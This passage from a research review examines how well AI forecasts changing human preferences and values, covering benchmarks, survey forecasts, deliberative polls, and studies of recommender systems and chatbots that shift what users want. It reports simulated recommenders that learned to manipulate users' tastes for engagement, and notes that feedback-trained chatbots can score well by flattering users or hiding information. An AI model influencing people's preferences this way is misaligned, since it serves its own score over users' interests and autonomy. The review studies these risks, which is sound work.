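Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but having the user state the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. So both models had failed to infer some changes that they could act on when told. Even then, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time, so failing to infer the change was not its only problem.

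The questions closest to forecasting are the 109 in which the life event was the only evidence that the user's preference had changed. The model had to infer the user's current preference from an old one and the event. Without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra got 20.2% of these right and Gemini 4 Argon got 51.4%.

Human annotators did better on a related but easier task. They knew which preference was in question and did not have to match it to a reply. They read the user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose the new preference from a list of five. On 36 cases where the event was the only evidence, the majority of three annotators picked the intended answer 83% of the time.

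Memory systems did not solve the problem either. Searching a history for passages similar to the question usually misses the conversation about the restaurant fire, because liking stories or plans never comes up in it. The two newer models did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations themselves. An assistant that keeps only what seemed important at the time may lose the evidence of a later change.

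HorizonBench can't show whether real people would change as its simulated users do. A language model generated Mei Ling's shift toward preferring plans, and the annotators' answers show only that people find most such changes plausible. A real restaurant owner might go through a fire and an award and still want a story before a debate. An assistant that had learned to expect a change after every major event would then predict her preferences less accurately than the no-change forecast.

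### A record of 160 people

Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to decide how often their invented users should change. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, ranging from spicy food and crowded places to taking risks and making sacrifices to help others. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated those six again at the next survey.

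The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition. That percentage depends heavily on the minimum move required.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events |
|---|---:|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
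| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these moves must be noise. Suppose inattention alone gives each rating a 10% chance of jumping by three points or more, independently of the others. At least two of six ratings would then jump about 11% of the time, even if no event affected anyone. The 17.5% therefore estimates how often ratings moved after an event, whether or not the event caused the change. The calculation leaves out events that participants reported as cancelled or delayed. Researchers could use these to estimate how much ratings move when the planned experience doesn't happen.

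The sample was also unusual. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale differently from others, and young single people may have less settled habits. Older people with families might show more change or less, so the 17.5% shouldn't be applied to them.

At every survey before the last, participants also predicted how they would rate the 52 preferences at each remaining survey, up to 12 weeks ahead. Each person made up to 21 forecasts per preference. They made similar forecasts for the preferences tied to their planned events, and when a rating differed from an earlier forecast by two points or more, they could explain why. These data address the question of who better predicts what people will want much more directly than data on births or jobs do.

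Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the self-forecasts were. They suggest using the data to test for projection bias, which would make people's forecasts vary less than their later ratings. However, noise in the ratings could produce the same pattern.

A better test would compare the errors of self-forecasts, the no-change forecast and a language model on the same later ratings. Researchers should give the model only what the participant had reported by the time of the forecast, including the description of the planned event. They could add a forecast based on the average of a person's earlier ratings, since a model can beat the no-change forecast just by smoothing out noise. They could also look separately at people whose ratings moved and stayed at the new level for several surveys, since an adviser would most need to foresee those changes.

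## Predicting shifts in public values and judgments people reach after reflection

A society's average opinion should be easier to forecast than one person's, because the noise in individual answers largely cancels out. But the average can move even if nobody changes their mind, as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. Coherent extrapolated volition would also require forecasting what people would conclude if they knew more and thought for longer. Researchers have tested models on predicting public opinion, people's reactions to new information, and the judgments people reach after a few minutes' thought.

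### Forecasting what Americans will value

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tested language models as forecasters using 16 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked Americans' attitudes since 1972. The questions covered subjects such as abortion, marijuana and trust in other people, and the models had to predict the percentage of people giving the more liberal answer.

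Ghenis chose a cut-off year, gave the model only the percentages from before it, and asked for a single percentage for a later year. He compared the model's forecasts with forecasts that assumed no change, forecasts that followed a straight line, and forecasts from two standard time-series methods. A language model may have read the later figures in training, so a fair test also requires that its training ended before the survey results came out.

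In the broadest test, GPT-3.5 predicted the 2024 figures from a 2010 starting point with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. In historical tests, language models also outperformed straight-line forecasts and time-series methods by a factor of 2.2.

GPT-3.5 got the direction right on 14 of the 15 questions where opinion moved. However, the liberal answer became more common on 13 of those 15, so predicting a liberal shift on every question would have worked nearly as well. Adding 5 points to every 2010 figure would have given an average error of 6.9. A forecaster could therefore have gained most of the model's advantage over the no-change forecast just by guessing that Americans would become more liberal.

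GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have included survey results from the 2010s, but the model's predictions show little sign of them. In 2018, 56% of Americans thought the country spent too little on racial issues. The model predicted 37% for 2024, close to the 2010 figure of 34%. The actual figure for 2024 was 51%.

The test of GPT-4o was cleaner, because its training ended in October 2023, before the GSS began collecting its 2024 answers in April 2024. One question was about sexual relations between people of the same sex, and the share of Americans who called them "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. The table compares GPT-4o's forecast with two simple ones based on the same six figures the model received.

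| Forecast for 2024 | Predicted share | Error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 |
| No change since 2021 | 62% | 7.3 |
| Straight line through the six figures | 60.6% | 5.9 |

The actual share was 54.7%. GPT-4o had predicted a range of 66% to 72% with 90% confidence. Across 17 questions, its 80% confidence ranges contained the true figure only 59% of the time.

Part of the fall may come from a change in survey method. The GSS interviewed people face to face until 2020, used a mix of methods in 2021 and then moved mainly to the web, where people may be franker about sensitive subjects. But the share was still 61% in 2022, so most of the fall came between two surveys that both relied mainly on the web. The share also fell in every age group, including by 10 points among people under 30, so younger generations replacing older ones can't explain the fall. Political scientists have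 found that gains for a minority can provoke organised opposition, and a model that mostly extends trends will miss such reversals.

Ghenis regards the fall as a short-term fluctuation and thinks the more important question for AI is how people's values would change if they had material security, good information and time to deliberate. As evidence that material conditions matter, Ghenis notes that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans gave the liberal answer in 2024, compared with 43% of the poorest. But richer people also differ from poorer people in education and where they live, so giving poorer people more money might not give them the same views.

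This also changes what the model is forecasting. Opinion in 2024 was a future preference that the GSS could measure, while opinion under abundance and careful deliberation is much closer to a reflective preference. If every miss counts as noise because the conditions were not right, no survey can show that such a forecast was wrong.

Even current public opinion can be hard for a model to predict. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that AI-generated survey respondents reproduced Americans' opinions poorly. The simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

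Exaggerated differences between groups could also distort forecasts. Suppose 60% of younger people and 50% of older people support a policy, but a model puts these figures at 75% and 35%. If each group is half the population, overall support is 55% either way. If the younger group then grows to 60% of the population and nobody changes their mind, real support rises to 56%, but the model predicts 59%.

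### Predicting how people respond to a message

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages, then compare their average answers. A model that could predict these differences might help work out what people would think with better information. The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and co-authors tested whether models could make such predictions in a *Nature* study of 70 American survey experiments, with 469 measured effects and nearly 120,000 participants.

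GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical American, a message from the experiment and the question that followed, and estimated how that person would answer. The researchers repeated this for many hypothetical people and took the difference in average answers between two messages as the predicted effect.

GPT-4's predictions of the effects in social science experiments correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. In the *Nature* version, correlations stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training ended, so memorized results alone do not explain the accuracy.

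GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. A researcher could correct this by halving every prediction, but only if the exaggeration is similar in new experiments. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, found that human forecasters also overestimated effects on average, although their average forecast was informative. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

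Predicting the average response to a message is only a small part of predicting informed preferences. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a new hospital tax from 50% to 53%. Three people in every hundred may have started supporting the tax, or 23 may have started supporting it while 20 stopped. A model can predict the three-point rise correctly without predicting who changed their mind, or even how many people did.

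An informed person also has to consider many facts together, and one fact can change the importance of another. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. Ten facts about the hospital tax would form 45 pairs that might interact.

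A survey experiment usually measures opinion soon after people read a message, before they have checked it or heard the other side. The message may not inform them. The *Nature* study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that can predict the effect of a misleading post has learned something about how people react, but not what they would want if they knew the truth.

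### From quick judgments to slow ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what a person would think after several minutes, using what that person and others thought after a few seconds. Considered judgments are harder to collect than quick ones because a single one can take hours of research. Ought, a research organisation that took part in the project, describes it on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* as a first step towards training fast AI systems to imitate careful human thinking.

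More than 800 people made over 25,000 probability judgments on two kinds of question. Some asked whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others asked whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and people could search the web before answering these.

On the quantity questions, people had 15 seconds to give a first answer, then one minute to revise it and three more minutes to revise it again. The three periods for political statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers then hid some of the final answers and asked several algorithms to predict them. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower is better.

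| Prediction of the final answer | Political statements | Quantities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Regression on all answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same, with most slow answers removed from training | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| The truth, with complete confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| People's average answer to true or false questions | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The regression had the lowest error of the algorithms that were not given the true answers. It used only how people's answers to a question changed over time, not the question's wording or who was answering. For political statements, its error was 10% lower than that of always predicting 50%, and for quantities it was 29% lower.

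Predicting that everyone would reach the right answer did much worse than predicting 50% every time. Even after using all the time they had, people were often unsure or wrong. An AI that knows all about Canada can't assume that the Dutch nurse would reach the same conclusion as the AI after a few days of reading. It would also have to predict what she would misunderstand and which facts would matter to her.

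Evans and colleagues describe their dataset as seriously flawed. Quick and slow answers were more alike than they had hoped, so there was little change to predict. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer of each kind, which made it hard to distinguish real differences between people from noise. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn which ones people would find difficult.

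Today's language models understand such questions far better, so they should largely overcome the last problem. They can't fix the first two, which require different tasks and more answers from each person. A new test should also include the no-change forecast, which the original comparison left out. This forecast assumes that a person's slow answer will be the same as their quick one.

Unlike many questions about what someone wants, these questions had right answers. The researchers also tried a task closer to preferences, in which scientists judged how useful a paper was for their own research, but too few volunteers took part. Ought later discontinued the app that collected the judgments. In *Predicting the Outcome of Deliberative Democracy* (2019), McKillop proposed extending prediction to organised public discussion, which gives people much longer to change their minds.

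### A weekend of deliberation

A Deliberative Poll measures people's opinions before and after they study and discuss an issue. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas for America in One Room. They read briefing materials checked by people with opposing views, questioned experts and talked in small groups with trained moderators. A control group of 844 voters who did not attend answered almost the same questions.

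*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' views on 47 policy proposals before and after deliberating. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans began far apart, with many people at the two ends of the scale. Views on some of these changed substantially. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for letting people who had arrived illegally as children stay rose from 36% to 61% among Republicans. The control group's views hardly changed.

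The average positions of the two parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. The gap could shrink even when both parties moved in the same direction. Support for cutting refugee numbers fell in both parties, but it fell further among Republicans, so the gap shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33. On a Green New Deal, a plan for major public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew slightly, from 4.59 to 4.98, though this could be chance.

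The results somewhat support the hope that people would agree more if they reflected together. But a gap of 2.33 points is still considerable, and two parties' averages can converge while many of their members still disagree. Fishkin and colleagues also report that in earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is relevant to the argument from misprediction, which assumes that better information would correct many mistaken wants.

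In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed the participants until after the 2020 presidential election and combined responses to the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
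| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants moved to the left on four issues and to the right on the economy, then mostly returned to their earlier views. On immigration, less than a third of the original shift remained after ten months. Health was an exception: the shift was small, but nearly all of it remained. When the researchers compared participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions appeared to disappear.

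A year after the weekend, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged. They found that participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. Participants were already somewhat more liberal than the control group at the start, but many moderate participants were more likely to choose Biden than predicted by a model based on the control group and people's initial views.

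For these voters' average opinion on immigration, the no-change forecast would have been off by 1.17 points at the end of the weekend but by only 0.33 points ten months later. A forecaster would have done well to ignore the deliberation when predicting what the voters would think months later, but would have needed to foresee its effects to predict what they would think after careful discussion. A good record of predicting people's later opinions would therefore be little evidence of an ability to predict the opinions they would reach through careful discussion.

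It is also unclear whether the voters' answers at the end of the weekend or their later ones are closer to their reflective preferences. Fishkin and colleagues favour the answers from the end of the weekend, when the arguments were fresh, and expect people to drift back once they return to their usual friends and news. Favouring those answers is reasonable if the voters later forgot what they had learned. But some may have thought further at home and decided that the discussion had swayed them too much. The scores alone can't show which of these happened.

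### Testing predictions of reflection

Nobody has observed a person who has learned every relevant fact, heard every argument and had unlimited time to think, so there is no accuracy figure for a model's predictions of what such a person would prefer. Researchers can test predictions only against the judgments people reach after limited reflection, such as four minutes on an arithmetic problem or a weekend of discussion in Dallas.

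Tests over short periods of reflection can still be useful. Before the next Deliberative Poll, researchers could give a model the briefing materials and each participant's initial answers, and record its predictions of their final answers. They could then compare its accuracy with that of a forecast of no change and a forecast based on the average shift in earlier polls. A model less accurate than either would be a poor choice for predicting the results of longer reflection, while one more accurate than both would have shown that it could predict how a weekend of discussion affects similar participants.

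A model that accurately predicts how people's views change over a weekend of discussion may not predict how they would change over a year of study. Suppose one model predicts the weekend's results by learning that people tend to soften their views after meeting opponents, and another predicts them equally well by identifying which arguments people will find convincing. The two models might make completely different predictions about the year of study, and the weekend's results would give no reason to prefer either.

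Researchers could train a model on the judgments people reach after an hour's reflection and test it on those they reach after a weekend's, then train it on weekends and test it on a month. If its accuracy held up each time, it would be more reasonable to trust it a little beyond the longest test. If accuracy fell quickly, it would make no sense to trust its predictions about unlimited reflection. Even a model that passed every test would have to extrapolate from a month to unlimited reflection, which no one has experienced and in which people may meet new arguments.

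Small errors could also accumulate. If a person might change their mind at 20 points during a long process of reflection, and a model had an independent 95% chance of predicting each one correctly, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. This would matter a great deal if an early change of mind permanently led people to a different conclusion, but it might matter little if they eventually reached the same conclusion by any route.

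Researchers can partly test whether reflection leads to a single answer by giving two randomly chosen groups the same materials in opposite orders. If the groups reach different conclusions, and further discussion doesn't resolve the difference, the process has no single answer, even over a weekend. If they agree, that is evidence that order didn't matter for those people and materials, though it might matter over a longer period.

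None of these tests can show that the process was the right one. The organisers of a Deliberative Poll have to choose which experts to invite, which arguments to include and how long participants talk. Carlsmith argues that different idealisations can produce different values, and his argument applies to those choices too.

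## When the system that forecasts a preference can also change it

In nearly all the tests described so far, people never saw the model's forecasts about them. But an AI assistant talks to the person and chooses what to show and recommend. If it expects the Dutch nurse to want to live in Canada, it might show her stories from contented migrants and job advertisements from Toronto. In three years she may want to live there because of what it showed her, and her answer will match the forecast. Preference influence is a change in what a person wants that an AI system's behaviour causes. A forecaster with enough of this influence can be accurate even if it has no skill at prediction.

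### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a woman would rate country music 4 out of 10 a year from now if nothing influenced her taste. A music service forecasts her rating and fills her playlists to match, which moves her rating 90% of the way from 4 to the forecast. If the service forecasts 8, her rating ends up at 4 + 0.9 × (8 − 4), or 7.6. The forecast is off by only 0.4 because the playlists raised her rating by 3.6 points. If the service had made the same forecast without changing her playlists, it would have been off by 4.

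The error in this example is always a tenth of the distance between the forecast and 4, so only a forecast of 4 comes exactly true. With a pull of 100%, every forecast would come true, and the service could choose whichever one suited it, such as a forecast that a listener will come to like the music with the lowest royalties.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes that follow from people acting on its predictions would not change it. In the music example, the stable forecast is 4. Suppose the service forecast 8 for one listener, saw an outcome of 7.6, forecast 7.6 for the next listener with the same underlying taste, and so on. Its forecasts would slowly approach 4, but after ten rounds they would still be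 about 5.4.

A stable model need not be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines a model as performatively optimal if its average error on the data it brings about is as low as possible. Retraining can miss this optimum because it fits the latest data without accounting for the different data that another model would have produced. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that search for a stable model settle on the one with the highest error of any model.

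Even the optimal model is optimal only for accuracy, and its forecasts may leave people worse off. If a school's software forecasts that a girl will drop out, her teachers may give up on her, and then she does drop out. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose an adviser warns the nurse that she will lose touch with her friends if she emigrates, so she rings them every Sunday after she moves and keeps them. The warning helped her, but it would score worse for accuracy than the forecast about the girl because it turned out to be false.

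In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, in which a model finds patterns that already exist, from steering, in which its predictions influence people. Checking predictions against outcomes may not reveal which has happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* explains that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes, meaning that no practical test could tell the predictions and outcomes apart.

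A system can also seem to improve because its mix of users changes, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out. Suppose 60 of a news site's 100 readers like angry headlines, and its software predicts that all 100 do, so it is right about 60% of them. If 30 of the other 40 leave because they dislike the headlines, the software will be right about 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, even though nobody's taste has changed.

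### A formal model of changing wants

Researchers usually train an AI to act for people on the assumption that each person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Micah Carroll wrote with four co-authors, drops that assumption. Its model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

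- a set of states, S, which are situations in the outside world;
- a set of cognitive states, Θ, each of which covers whatever affects the person's judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions, A, that the AI can take;
- a transition function, T, which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, for each cognitive state θ.

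The AI's actions can affect both the world and the person's cognitive state, so it can earn a higher score by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please. In this model, an AI influences a person if their reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the AI had always done nothing.

Carroll and co-authors illustrate this with Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and scores seeing them at −100. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing more at +100. If it then does nothing, he goes back to disliking them. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that there are two periods. Each plan's total score then depends on whether we use Bob's original preferences or those he has as a conspiracy theorist.

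| The AI's plan | Initial Bob judges | Current Bob judges | Final Bob judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show them in period 1 only | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Show them in period 2 only | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Show them in both periods | −200 | 0 | +200 |

The AI should leave Bob alone if it goes by his initial preferences, but convert him at once and keep him converted if it goes by his final ones. If it judges each period by what Bob wants at the time, the first and last plans tie, but a third period would add 100 points to the score for converting him, and ten periods would bring that score to 800. A unanimity rule would allow only plans that both versions of Bob rate at least as highly as inaction. The unconverted Bob objects to every plan that includes conspiracy theories, so the AI would have to do nothing.

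An AI that converted Bob could also correctly forecast in period 1 that he would want conspiracy theories in period 2.

### Eight targets and their faults

The paper compares eight targets designers might give an AI and finds each one either encourages the AI to influence people in unwanted ways or makes it too cautious to be useful.

| Target | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
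| Real-time reward | What the person wants at each moment | Over a long period, changing the person often pays |
| Final reward | What the person wants at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | What the person wanted at the start | It can lock in early wants, including bad ones |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have wanted without the AI | The AI can't help people improve beyond that, and may still influence them |
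| Constrained real-time reward | Present wants, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | It often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the person's next judgment | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the person |
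| ParetoUD | Every set of wants the person could come to have | It often permits only inaction |

The weakness of real-time reward is quite general. Carroll and co-authors prove this for a simplified case in which the AI can change a person once and permanently. If the changed person would give clearly higher average scores than the AI could ever get from the unchanged one, changing them is the best plan over a long enough period. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are maximising something close to real-time reward.

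Using initial preferences seems safer because the AI gains nothing from creating new ones, but it also gives the AI a reason to preserve the old ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, it will try to keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. An AI can also change someone by giving them what they first wanted. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. The same example counts against natural shifts and privileged reward.

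Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by flattering them or hiding information from them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward because it treats one idealised set of wants as correct.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, is a stricter version of the unanimity rule. The AI may use only plans that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. Among these, it must choose one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This protects every version of Bob, but the AI can do nothing for him.

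### Recommenders with simulated users

Computer simulations are the weakest evidence about real people, because programmers decide how the simulated users' tastes change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who chose items from lists and gradually adjusted their tastes to what they expected to see. One recommender was designed to maximise engagement with the next item only. Another planned ahead to maximise engagement over the whole series, and a third did the same but was penalised for changing users' tastes.

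The table shows how much value users got from what they chose, as judged by three sets of tastes. The researchers used the tastes that users developed with random recommendations as a stand-in for the tastes they would have developed naturally.

| Tastes used to judge the choices | Next item only | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
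| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone towards the same tastes. What these users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The recommender that looked only at the next item moved people in the same direction, but not as far.

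Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users so that those with certain tastes chose less randomly, so the recommender could get more engagement by making users more predictable. They acknowledge choosing conditions that would reward manipulation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result, in which a standard learning algorithm came to recommend items that changed simulated users' preferences. These simulations show that ordinary training methods can learn to influence preferences when doing so is rewarded, but not how often it is rewarded with real users.

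### Experiments on social media feeds

Field experiments measure changes in real people, though usually in their political views. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023. One feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and the other showed posts that X's algorithm chose and ordered.

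Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the two parties did not reliably change.

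Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Such results can't rule out that an algorithm changed people when they first used it. They also suggest that removing a system may not bring back the preferences people had before.

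Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). They used a language model to show people more or fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This changed how people felt about the other party, and seeing such posts immediately made them sadder and angrier. So far, only the simulations have shown that a feed can become better at predicting people by changing them, since neither experiment tested this.

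### Conversations that change opinions

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people talk to an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, with 76,977 British adults. Most discussed a political issue for about nine minutes with one of 19 models that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by an average of 11.8 points on a 100-point scale.

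Giving models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some cases demographic details, made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Language models are still poor at predicting how one person differs from another, but this evidently doesn't stop them from changing people's opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This method made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

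An AI may influence people without trying to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who talked to an AI then gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to social ones.

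In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people chatted for five minutes with either a bot that represented the other political side or one that talked about cats and dogs. The table shows how long the effects of each kind of conversation lasted.

| What changed | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Up to 11.8 points | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
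| Warmth towards the other side | 9.75 points (0.46 standard deviations) | About 0.15 standard deviations after a week |
| Weight on personal over social values | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | No reliable difference by the next task |

Rahman and colleagues also cite work by Teng and co-authors in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A forecaster with data only from just after a conversation would therefore overestimate how much the conversation had changed people.

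### Coming to want the AI itself

Some experiments measure whether using an AI makes people want more of it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had asked for a human.

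Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those with personal topics to discuss, the share who said they would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who said they would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Neither share changed much among those with non-personal topics. The researchers did not track whom people actually turned to. Some of the change may also be ordinary learning, since people in the five-minute experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected.

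In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it act more or less like a friend. 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, the friendlier versions left people 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, without detectably improving their emotional or social health. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the friendlier versions made no reliable difference to this interest a month later.

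If a company used such data to forecast growing demand for friendly AI, it would be right, but partly because its own product had created the demand. The forecast would not be evidence that people were better off.

Influencing what people say may not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers asked 450 people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and the rest decided without a conversation. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. This was a single decision about money, but it is a reason not to assume that a shift of several points on an opinion scale will change someone's choices.

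### Comparing people with their uninfluenced selves

One remedy is to compare what people come to want with what they would have wanted without the system. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but a company can estimate the average difference by keeping a randomly chosen group away from the system. It could also have the forecaster make sealed forecasts about that group. If those forecasts were much less accurate than the ones about users, the system's influence would be a likely reason. In the music example, the error would be 0.4 for users and 4 for the group kept away.

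Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. It is also hard to say what life without the system would be like. Random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues used for comparison, would shape people's tastes too, and someone who stopped using an assistant might spend the time on a worse website. People's wants don't always develop well without AI. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right comparison depends on a person's culture and stage of life, so designers would have to make a judgment that users might dispute.

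### Penalties and limits

Designers could also train a system to avoid changing people's preferences, as Carroll and colleagues did with their third recommender. It did almost as well when it trained on a model of users learned from records of earlier choices, which are all a real company would have. However, the researchers judged it partly by measures its training had rewarded, so some improvement was expected. It also got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version, which would give a company that earns money from engagement a reason not to use it.

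*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and in total. Both are necessary. With only a monthly limit of half a point, the music service could still move its listener by 3.6 points in eight months. A total limit of two points would prevent this. But a limit on size doesn't distinguish good changes from harmful ones, so it would also stop a fitness coach from raising someone's liking for exercise from 4 to 7, while allowing a harmful change of one point.

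### Short planning horizons

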